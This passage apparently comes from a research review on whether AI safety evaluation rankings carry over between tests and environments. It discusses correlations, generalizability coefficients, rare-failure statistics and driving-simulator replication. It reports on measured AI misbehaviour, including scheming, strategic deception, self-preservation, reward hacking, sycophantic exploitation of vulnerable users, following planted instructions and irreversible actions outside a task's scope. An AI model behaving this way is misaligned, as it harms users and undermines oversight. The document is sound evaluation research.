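Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much closer agreement between two tests that different people had designed. The two OpenAI researchers had 15 models from four companies write new replies to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models through invented conversations. Petri targets severe failures such as deception, undermining oversight and self-preservation.

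Eleven models had scores on both tests. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model moved two places, past two others, each of those two shifted one place, and the remaining eight kept their ranks.

The result is surprising because the tests have so little in common. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary failures, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, both tests would measure general quality, and their agreement would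 be little evidence about severe failures. Comparing WildChat's ranking with one based only on Petri's most severe scenarios would help to decide between the two explanations.

The judge in this comparison had no fixed list of faults to look for and may have favoured models from its own company. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models (0.971), though o3 could share the same bias. Such favouritism would more likely lower the agreement with Petri than raise it. The age of the models is a bigger concern. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time in both sets of scores, and if newer models do better on both tests, that alone will produce much of the agreement.

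### Correlations across many tests

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared many more tests on a narrower group of models. They scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, which covered scheming, sycophancy, factual accuracy, reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) and other behavior. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of evaluations.

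The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. Shuffling the scores at random 10,000 times gave averages between -0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases, so the evaluations have a little in common. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.107 means that two evaluations rank a pair of models in the same order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even evaluations of the same behaviour sometimes disagreed. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not.

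Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common factor by calculating the first principal component, the weighted average of the evaluations that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. They also left out each evaluation in turn, built the component from the others and used it to predict the models' ranking on the one left out. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.288, which fell to 0.165 after the researchers removed the part of each score that general capability could explain.

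A training experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that an ordering can carry over. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model partly on conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and gave a comparison model the same amount of training on standard data. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other people or teams. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of those 44, and the model was significantly worse on 3 evaluations. The ranking covers only two models, but it held across most of the tests.

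This is compatible with the weak correlations among released models, because training aimed at good conduct in general may create a larger difference shared across tests than the many unrelated changes between released models do. But refusals make some of the gains harder to interpret. On a test of scheming, the refusal rate rose from 27% to 37%, and the two models scored almost the same on the questions they both answered (0.549 and 0.551).

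In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) found a much stronger common factor. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The average Pearson correlation between two behaviours, calculated from the scores instead of the ranks, was 0.540. This corresponds to about two in three pairs of models being in the same order on both behaviours. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Petrova and Burden interpret it as a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

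Self-preservation was an exception, because a model's general score is almost no help in predicting its score on self-preservation. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and the square of the loading is the share of variation they have in common. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, so it shared 93% of its variation with the general factor. Self-preservation had a loading of -0.113 and shared about 1%. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative sign inconsistently, though the sign hardly matters when the loading is this small. A score of 5 is the best for every behaviour, so a negative loading should mean that generally well-behaved models do slightly worse on self-preservation, but in one passage they take it to mean that such models show less of it.

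The common factor warrants caution for several reasons. One team assembled all the scenarios and one model judged the responses, so quirks of either could make the behaviours look more closely related than they are. Petrova and Burden had capability scores for 19 of the models, and these correlated at 0.72 with the common factor, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained by capability. They also acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours, and that the pattern could arise because developers train against many kinds of misconduct at once.

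### A wide spread makes agreement easy

The choice of models may explain much of the difference between 0.540 and 0.107. Petrova and Burden used models from nine companies, with average scores from 2.92 to 4.66 on the five-point scale, while Jagadeesh and colleagues used models from one company.

Suppose that a model's score on a test is the sum of its general quality and a part specific to that test. If general quality has variance $\sigma_g^2$ across the chosen models and the specific part has variance $\sigma_s^2$, the correlation between two tests is

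$$r=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

If the tests stay the same but the models' general quality is only a third as spread out, $\sigma_g^2$ is divided by nine and a correlation of 0.54 drops to about 0.12. Two sets of equally good tests could therefore produce averages as different as these. The calculation doesn't prove that spread is the reason for the difference, since the two teams also used different tests, judges and kinds of correlation.

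Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, provide data that show the effect within a single study. They gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, such as changing the password of a payment account. Each task had a clean version and versions with up to four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks for a different outcome.
- Text planted in a record tells the model to do something unrelated.
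- A message invites the model to change an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A tool reports an error without revealing whether the action went through.

The average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean world to 31.3% with all the hazards that suited the task.

The published success rates with and without hazards have a rank correlation of about 0.82 across all 16 models. Among the eight models that did best without hazards, the correlation is about 0.04. Those eight take the top eight places in both conditions, so the high overall correlation comes largely from the gap between the stronger and weaker halves. Within the stronger half, GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth to first when hazards were added, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth.

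Some of this reshuffling means little, because three of the eight models completed between 92.4% and 92.5% of the clean tasks. The models differed far more under hazards, where Astra still completed 72.5% of the tasks and Gemini completed 27.5%.

The ranking also depends on the type of hazard. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks in the clean world and 96.2% when errors were unclear, but only 53.2% when a message invited it to change another app. Among the eight strongest models, the rankings under these two hazards are nearly opposite, with a correlation of about -0.71. Chance may have contributed, because there are only eight models and this is the most extreme result among the six possible pairs of hazards.

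The order of the strongest models changed across variants of a single environment, even though the tasks, instructions and correct results stayed the same.

### Scaffolds, benchmarks and the generalizability coefficient

The example at the start of this section comes from a follow-up to a larger experiment in which Gringras varied both the test and the scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, prompts it to revise its work or divides a task into parts. Six models from six companies answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras pre-registered the hypotheses and main analysis but added one benchmark and one model later.

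The published figures have changed since Gringras first reported them. Gringras's forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, about an earlier version of the paper, reported 62,808 observations, with the choice of benchmark explaining 19.3% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.4%. The October 2026 version of the paper excludes 2,696 of those records, mostly sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model Gringras had meant to test. In the remaining 60,112 observations, the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation and the scaffold 0.5%.

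These percentages are not evidence that rankings change, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. When answering directly, the models resisted sycophancy 33.8% of the time but gave truthful answers to 83.5% of the questions about misconceptions. If a harder benchmark lowers every model's score equally, the order stays the same. A change in order comes from the model-by-environment interaction, the part of a model's failure rate that neither the model nor the environment explains alone.

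The generalizability coefficient takes this interaction into account. In its simplest form, for scores averaged over $k$ tests, it is

$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_i^2/k}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the stable differences between models, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance due to the interaction and random error. Averaging over more tests shrinks the last term, because tests that happen to suit a model offset tests that don't. If $G=1$, a new set of similar tests would reproduce the differences between the models' averages exactly, and if $G=0$, none of those differences is stable.

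In a forum post, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.752) and concluded that rankings reverse completely depending on the benchmark. The corrected coefficient is 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879). Both intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. Under the simple formula, applied to the four benchmarks and ignoring the scaffolds, a coefficient of 0.251 implies an average correlation of about 0.08 between two benchmarks, while 0.879 implies about 0.65. To reach a coefficient of 0.8, a tester would need about 48 such benchmarks if the true value is 0.251 but only three if it is 0.879, and no number would be enough if it is zero.

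The interval is wide because the study has only six models and four benchmarks. With tens of thousands of answers, each model's score on each benchmark is precise, but this doesn't show how the models would rank on other benchmarks. The same problem arises when a team repeats a few scenarios many times instead of writing new ones. Gringras now concludes, more modestly, that deployment decisions should not be based on a single composite score, and the evidence does support that.

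One scaffold asks the model to split a question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers. It raised the average score on the sycophancy benchmark by only 0.4 points but had a large effect on individual models. Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2.

The scaffold had removed the answer choices from most of the parts, so the model treated them as open questions. When Gringras restored the choices for a sample of questions on bias and misconceptions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their lost score, but Llama 4 recovered none. Gringras had built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus, the overall loss from this scaffold is still 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 when Opus is included.

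Answer format affected scores even without a scaffold that splits up the question. In the follow-up experiment, average resistance to sycophancy was 33.7% when models chose from listed answers and 53.3% when they answered in their own words. On the bias questions, the averages were 94.3% and 99.2%. The forum post had given 83.0% for the listed answers, which made the gap look more than three times as large. A program scored the listed answers and a language model scored the free ones, so the scoring may account for part of the difference.

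The bias questions also show that a ranking becomes unreliable when failures are rare. When the five models chose from listed answers, the best and worst were 6.7 points apart. When they answered in their own words, they failed only 5 times in 600 answers, too few to support a ranking. Three of those failures came from Llama 4.

### Averages agree more than single tests do

The generalizability coefficient also helps to explain how WildChat and Petri could agree so closely when most pairs of tests agree so little. In terms of the average correlation $r$ between two tests, the simple formula becomes

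$$G=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This is also the expected correlation between an average over $k$ tests and an average over $k$ new tests of the same kind. With $k=33$ and the average correlation of 0.107 that Jagadeesh and colleagues found, it is about 0.80. Two broad averages could therefore rank models similarly even though the individual tests correlate only weakly with each other.

A high correlation is more likely here because WildChat and Petri both produce overall scores that cover many kinds of failure, and because Sheahan and Carroll compared models from more than one company. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes the tests are interchangeable, and the reward-hacking tests and self-preservation scenarios show that they aren't.

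An overall ranking is also less useful when the danger comes from one specific kind of failure. *Pressure Reveals Character* suggests using a general alignment score to predict how a model will do on untested behaviours. That might work for strategic deception, which follows the general factor closely, but it would fail for self-preservation. Before testing a new behaviour, no one knows which of the two it will resemble.

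### When a test score predicts harm in only one environment

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* directly tests whether benchmark scores predict harm elsewhere. The team trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments with simulated users. Half of the users rewarded replies that pleased them in the short term, even if the advice was harmful. The team measured how much more harmful each model's replies to these users became than its replies to the others, then compared this difference with the model's earlier benchmark scores.

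In Action Advice, users ask a general chatbot whether to take up something harmful, such as smoking to stay thin. Models that resisted sycophancy better on an existing benchmark exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of -0.87. In Therapy Talk, where a chatbot hears from people who already have such problems, the correlation was +0.31, which is not statistically significant with only 11 models. In an environment about political opinions, it was -0.57, which is also not significant.

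The team's explanation is that the environments reveal susceptible users in different ways. In Action Advice, the main clue is that a user writes as if seeking approval, and a model that looks for what the user wants to hear will detect this. In Therapy Talk, the model's instructions describe the user as easily persuaded, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

Model size may also be involved. Larger models did more harm in Action Advice (0.81) and less in Therapy Talk (-0.84). Since earlier research has linked size to sycophancy, the sycophancy score may partly reflect size.

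Models that did better on DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination, did less harm in Therapy Talk (a correlation of -0.64) but more in the political environment (+0.65). But the team compared seven safety benchmarks with three environments, and we should expect about one of those 21 correlations to appear significant by chance.

This is a harder test than comparing two scores for the same finished model, because training changed the models after they were benchmarked. It is still relevant to developers, who may want to know before training which model will learn to exploit its users. Developers could use the benchmarks to predict this only if they already knew a good deal about the environment.

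### Few of these rankings concern rare failures

None of these comparisons ranks models by how often they cause a catastrophic outcome. The table lists the models each comparison used and what its scores measured.

| Comparison | Models | Agreement | What the scores measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and Petri (Sheahan and Carroll) | 11, from several companies | 0.973 | Any fault in a reply; Petri's overall score |
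| 33 alignment evaluations (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | 13, all from OpenAI | 0.107 on average | Many kinds of conduct, including scheming and sabotage |
| 37 behaviours (Petrova and Burden) | 24, from nine companies | 0.540 on average (Pearson) | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Four benchmarks (Gringras) | 6, from six companies | Generalizability coefficient 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) | Bias, misconceptions, sycophancy and refusals |
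| Clean and hazardous tasks (Lia and Dipta) | 16, from weak to strong | 0.82 overall, 0.04 among the strongest eight | Task success |
| Sycophancy scores and later harm (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*) | 11 small open models | -0.87 to +0.31, where negative means the safer score predicts less harm | Average severity of harmful replies |

An overall score mostly reflects common failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would add about one failure to a model's total in the WildChat comparison, which is unlikely to change its rank. In Gringras's main experiment, about 24% of direct answers counted as unsafe. According to the forum post, the benchmarks did not measure consequential harms.

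Some of the tests concern severe conduct, but they either contain few scenarios or make the failure common. Petrova and Burden used an average of 24 scenarios for each behaviour. If a model went through 24 scenarios once and never tried to preserve itself, its true failure rate could still be about 12%. Jagadeesh and colleagues included deliberately difficult tests, and their comparison model misbehaved in 68% of runs on scheming and 91% on deceptive tool use. Tests like these can separate models with few runs, but they rank models by their behaviour under strong pressure, and the order may differ when the failure is rare.

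Lia and Dipta recorded one type of outcome that is closer to a catastrophe, an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task. Such effects occurred on average in 1.5% of clean runs and 20.0% of runs with all the hazards. At a rate of 1.5%, running each of the 618 clean tasks once would produce about nine cases, too few to reliably distinguish a model from one that causes a third as many.

Sheahan and Carroll came closest to ranking models on rare failures in a separate experiment with five OpenAI models. They graded replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations for specific faults, such as lying about tool use, and compared the models' ranking with their ranking in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories of fault, some of them very rare. A fault with a 0.003% rate would appear about three times in 100,000 replies, so a few replies could decide the ranking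 in the rarest categories.

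## Why can rankings agree when the rarest failures do not?

A group of models can rank in the same order in two environments even if a different model causes the worst failures in each. Common failures may dominate the overall score, or catastrophes may be much less likely in one environment than in the other. The models' scores in the two environments may also be related except at the extremes. The failure that first drew attention may have been partly bad luck. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each produces a different pattern in the data.

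### Common failures dominate an overall score

Suppose three models each write 10,000 replies in each of two environments. Testers count ordinary faults, such as invented facts, and severe ones, such as destroying a user's data. This example treats the counts as long-run frequencies.

| Model | First environment: ordinary | Severe | Total | Second environment: ordinary | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
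| A | 300 | 1 | 301 | 500 | 12 | 512 |
| B | 600 | 9 | 609 | 900 | 2 | 902 |
| C | 1,000 | 3 | 1,003 | 1,400 | 5 | 1,405 |

Ranked by total faults, A is the safest and C the least safe in both environments, so the rank correlation is 1. Ranked by severe faults alone, the order from safest to least safe is A, C, B in the first environment and B, C, A in the second, so the correlation is -1. In the first environment, B's total would become worse than C's only if a severe fault counted about 67 times as much as an ordinary one. If Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is right, WildChat and Petri agree closely for a similar reason.

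*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of a model that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety had been one of four equally weighted components, those failures would have lowered the overall score by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

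Their separate safety score can also hide rare, serious failures. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. A model that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits a serious violation in 1%.

However, average scores sometimes rank models in nearly the same order as their worst results do. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models judge the replies of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They compared each model's average risk score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts (its conditional value at risk). The two measures rank the models almost identically in the published figures, although the paper emphasises how much they can diverge. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, which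 gives a rank correlation of 0.99. Any two models whose worst-5% averages differ by a factor of two also have overall averages that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

Rankings can agree partly because the risk score rises steeply with severity, so the worst 5% of prompts contribute between about 19% and 53% of each model's average. The worst 5% is also one prompt in 20, so these results are little evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 replies.

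Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed once rarer failures were included. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but more after about 1,000 samples per request. A few samples mainly reveal the requests that a model answers often. Taking many more samples also reveals requests that it answers very occasionally, and Llama had more of these. The requests and the judge stayed the same, so the choice of environment can't explain the reversal.

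The effect of composition can be recognised when the ranking by severe failures differs from the overall ranking within a single environment, with enough severe failures to rule out chance. Composition explains why a disagreement about severe failures doesn't show up in the total. It doesn't explain why the ranking by severe failures changed between the two environments in the table, which needs one of the explanations below.

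### One environment makes every failure rarer

The log-odds of failure provide a convenient way to separate the effect of a model from that of an environment. If model $m$ fails in environment $e$ with probability $p_{me}$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{me}}{1-p_{me}}=\alpha_m+\beta_e+\gamma_{me}.$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the model's general tendency to fail, $\beta_e$ is how readily the environment produces failures, and $\gamma_{me}$ is the model-by-environment interaction. If every $\gamma_{me}$ is zero, moving to another environment adds the same amount to every model's log-odds of failure, so the order of the true failure rates can't change.

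Suppose the second environment lowers the log-odds by 3, which divides the odds by about 20. The table shows the effect on three models, first with no interaction and then with interaction terms of -1.5 for A, 0 for B and +1.5 for C.

| Model | First environment | Second, no interaction | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 runs there | Second, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.55% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
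| B | 2% | 0.10% | 36% | 0.10% |
| C | 1% | 0.05% | 60% | 0.22% |

Without an interaction, the true order stays the same but may be impossible to detect. If each model is run 1,000 times in the first environment, B fails more often than C in about 96% of such tests. In the second environment, B fails more often in only 47% of tests, the two tie in 35%, and C fails more often in 18%. A team that saw no catastrophes from C, or saw B and C in the wrong order, might conclude that the finding had not carried over, even though only the difficulty had changed.

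The ratio of two models' odds of failure can distinguish a change in difficulty from an interaction. A's odds are 11 times C's in the first environment, and without an interaction they would also be 11 times C's in the second. If more runs bring the observed ratio close to 11, the models have kept their relative positions and the second environment simply produces fewer failures.

### Some models react differently to the change

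With the interaction terms, A's odds of failure fall from 11 times C's to about half of C's. The order from most to least dangerous changes from A, B, C to C, A, B. Showing that C is worse than A would take roughly 26,000 runs of each, because both failure rates are now so low.

The interaction in this example is large, but the scaffold that split up Gringras's sycophancy questions produced one of the same kind. Llama 4 Maverick's odds of a sycophantic answer were nearly eight times Claude Opus 4.6's without the scaffold and about 1.1 times with it. A shift common to both models could not cause this, because the scaffold made Llama less sycophantic and Opus more so.

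Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a more detailed log-odds model to 29,923 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks. They treated the scaffold as one of the conditions that might change the ranking, and estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard), partly because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

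More tasks can't remove this kind of disagreement. Unlimited runs in each environment would eliminate random error from the generalizability coefficient but leave the interaction between model and environment, which only more environments can average out. With two environments and equal variance for the model and interaction terms, the coefficient can't exceed 0.67. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise projected reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are for task success, and nobody has estimated the corresponding variances for catastrophes.

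An interaction can appear in a small group of models where there is none. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks with a test of whether they recognise harmless records as harmless. The rank correlation was -0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what we would expect if the scores were unrelated.

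The two tests still ranked individual models very differently. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on harmful tasks and worst on harmless records. But the tests measure different behaviour, so this doesn't show how an environment would affect a single kind of failure. The score for harmful tasks also gives credit for any step a model fails to complete, so a model can look safe because it is not very capable.

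A real interaction changes the odds ratio by more than chance would explain, and the change persists in new runs. A team can estimate how much change chance produces by simulating data with the same number of runs and no interaction. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which separates models' preferences from the effects of the measurement method, points out that a share of variance can't be interpreted until the reader knows what the same calculation gives when there is no effect. The 18% of samples that put B and C in the wrong order is a baseline of this kind.

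### Scores can correlate strongly and still differ at the extremes

Correlation measures how two scores are related across their whole range, while tail dependence measures whether they reach their extremes together. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* notes that even rank-based measures of agreement are a poor guide to extreme events, because they are calculated from the whole distribution. This applies to Spearman's correlation too.

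Imagine a very large population of models, each with a danger score $X$ in one environment and $Y$ in another. Take the worst 1% in the first environment and find what share of them are also in the worst 1% in the second. Then do the same for the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on. The tail dependence coefficient is the value this share approaches. *Modeling short-ranged dependence in block extrema with application to polar temperature data* (2020) writes it as

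$$\chi=\lim_{u\to 1}P\big(F_Y(Y)>u \mid F_X(X)>u\big),$$

where $F_X(X)$ is the share of models that score no higher than $X$ in the first environment, and $F_Y(Y)$ is the same for the second.

If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, $\chi$ is zero for any correlation below 1, a result that *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) traces to Sibuya (1960). For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and both scores are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a model that scores $z$ in the first environment scores $0.8z$ in the second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. To also score $z$ in the second environment, it has to exceed that average by $0.2z$, which is $z/3$ times the smaller standard deviation. This gap grows with $z$, so the chance of closing it falls towards zero.

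The table compares this case with a second one, in which 30% of models have identical scores in both environments and the scores of the other 70% are unrelated. The correlation in the second case is only 0.3.

| Worst group in the first environment | Share also in the worst group in the second: normal scores, correlation 0.8 | 30% identical, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 56% | 37% |
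| Worst 1% | 38% | 31% |
| Worst 0.1% | 26% | 30% |
| Worst 0.01% | 19% | 30% |
| Worst one in a million | 10% | 30% |

Of two pairs of scores, the pair with the much higher correlation can agree more about ordinary differences between models but less about which models are most extreme. The other pair could agree more about the extremes if a minority of models have a flaw that affects both scores.

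Scores in two environments can be usefully related even when their tail dependence is zero. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that zero tail dependence does not imply independence in the tail. If the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, a model in the worst 0.1% in one environment is about 260 times as likely as a randomly chosen model to be in the worst 0.1% in the other.

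The agreement also fades slowly. *Modeling asymptotically independent spatial extremes based on Laplace random fields* (2015) gives a second coefficient that measures how fast it fades. For normal scores, this coefficient is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Here it is 0.9, so each tenfold increase in rarity, far enough into the tail, multiplies the share by about 0.77.

If the model terms and interaction terms in the log-odds model both follow normal distributions, as Hardy and colleagues assume, then two environments' log-odds are jointly normal, and any interaction at all makes the tail dependence $\chi$ zero. An interaction with a quarter of the variance of the model terms gives the correlation of 0.8 in the example. Whether catastrophic tendencies follow normal distributions is an open question, and the answer makes a large difference to the worst cases.

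If this explanation is right, agreement should weaken steadily as the threshold becomes stricter, even though the kind of failure counted stays the same. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) reports this pattern in one dataset, where the estimated share fell towards zero as the threshold rose. A single large interaction would instead change a particular model's place in the ranking, perhaps at ordinary failure rates.

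Researchers can't currently run this check by comparing models, because a group of 20 models is too small to have a worst 0.1%. They could instead run it on thousands of scenarios, by giving one model a matched version of each scenario in both environments. Someone has to construct the matches, so this works better for variants of one environment than for environments designed separately.

### The worst scenario was partly unlucky

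Suppose a team writes 50 scenarios, and a model's true failure rate is 1% in every one of them. The team runs each scenario 100 times and reports the one with the most failures. Each scenario has about a 1.8% chance of producing four or more failures, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 50 does. The highest count averages 3.8, so the reported scenario has, on average, an apparent failure rate of nearly 4%, even though its true rate is 1%, like the others.

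A second team that rebuilds this scenario and runs it 100 times should expect one failure. It has a 98% chance of seeing fewer than four and a 37% chance of seeing none. The failure would then seem milder or gone, even if the second environment reproduced the first perfectly.

The model's average over all 50 scenarios is much more stable because it uses 5,000 runs, which gives it a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points. Another model with a rate of 2% would almost certainly rank as more dangerous in both environments, even though the most striking result did not carry over.

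Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines its size in three ways, two of which are useful here. One compares the selected option's estimate with that option's true mean, and the other compares it with the true mean of the truly best option. Both give 2.8 points in the example because every scenario has the same true rate. When the true rates differ, the first definition is more relevant to carry-over, because a second team tests the scenario that the first team selected.

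Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the same effect on leaderboards of AI models in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models shared first place with a score of 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They scaled this excess to the full number of tasks and estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

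They also split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored the same models on the other. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points, which the correction reduced to 0.73. Scores near the bottom of a ranking tend instead to be too low, because some of those models were unlucky. Similarly, a scenario that a team dismisses because it produced no failures may be more dangerous than it looks.

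Selection is the easiest explanation to check, because it predicts that the failure rate will also drop when the scenario is rerun in the original environment. The first team can run its worst scenario another 300 times there and count only the new failures. It should see about 12 if the true rate is 4%, and about three if it is 1%. A drop to 1% suggests that the earlier, higher rate was luck. If the scenario still fails 4% of the time in the original environment but only 1% of the time in the second, something about the environments must differ.

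## Do failures found in one driving simulator recur in a second?

Engineers have tested this by finding scenarios in which self-driving software fails in one simulator, then running the same scenarios in a simulator built by someone else. The share of failures that recur has ranged from under 10% to about 90%, depending on which two simulators they used and which one they searched for failures first.

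### One pedestrian, two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, a car drives down a straight street while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers describe each scenario: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. So moving a scenario to the other simulator meant converting units and coordinates. The researchers left out buildings and shadows to make the scenes alike, but the pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman with a different running style in Pro-SiVIC.

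A scenario counted as critical if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or within half a second of a collision, and as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. A search algorithm adjusted the five numbers to bring the car and pedestrian closer together, and produced 400 critical scenarios in each simulator. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios (57%) and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones (59%). Judging by these totals, the finding carried over almost exactly.

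The researchers then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Result in the first simulator | Scenarios | Pedestrian missed in the second | Detected, still critical | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan: missed | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan: detected | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC: missed | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC: detected | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

Only 34% of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. A violation in PreScan only weakly predicted one in Pro-SiVIC, where PeVi also failed in 22% of the scenarios it had handled correctly in PreScan.

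Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough for the scenario to count as critical. In the other 45, they still came that close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The search probably made violations less likely to recur, because it favoured scenarios in which the two paths met in one particular simulator, and a small difference in how the simulated car or pedestrian moves can keep the paths from meeting. The scenarios were selected by a search, so none of these percentages estimates how often PeVi fails on ordinary streets.

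The conditions that led to failure only partly carried over between the simulators. In PreScan, the best predictor of a violation was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent pattern was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario from either simulator in which the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

Some measurements carried over better than others. When the researchers ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning area changed by at most a metre in 87% of scenarios. The shortest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. The simulated sensors supplied this time, which defaulted to four seconds when they did not detect the pedestrian, so a difference in detection could look like a large difference in timing. Borg and colleagues recommend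 defining failures by quantities that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal components. They expect this to make results more consistent, but did not test it.

### When one simulator gives two answers

A scenario can also pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator, which software testers call a flaky test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes the problem to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

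*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that when one scenario was run repeatedly in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, cars and pedestrians were up to 59 cm from their average position. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer was at 75% of capacity or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision. A 59 cm shift could easily change whether a car passes within a metre of someone.

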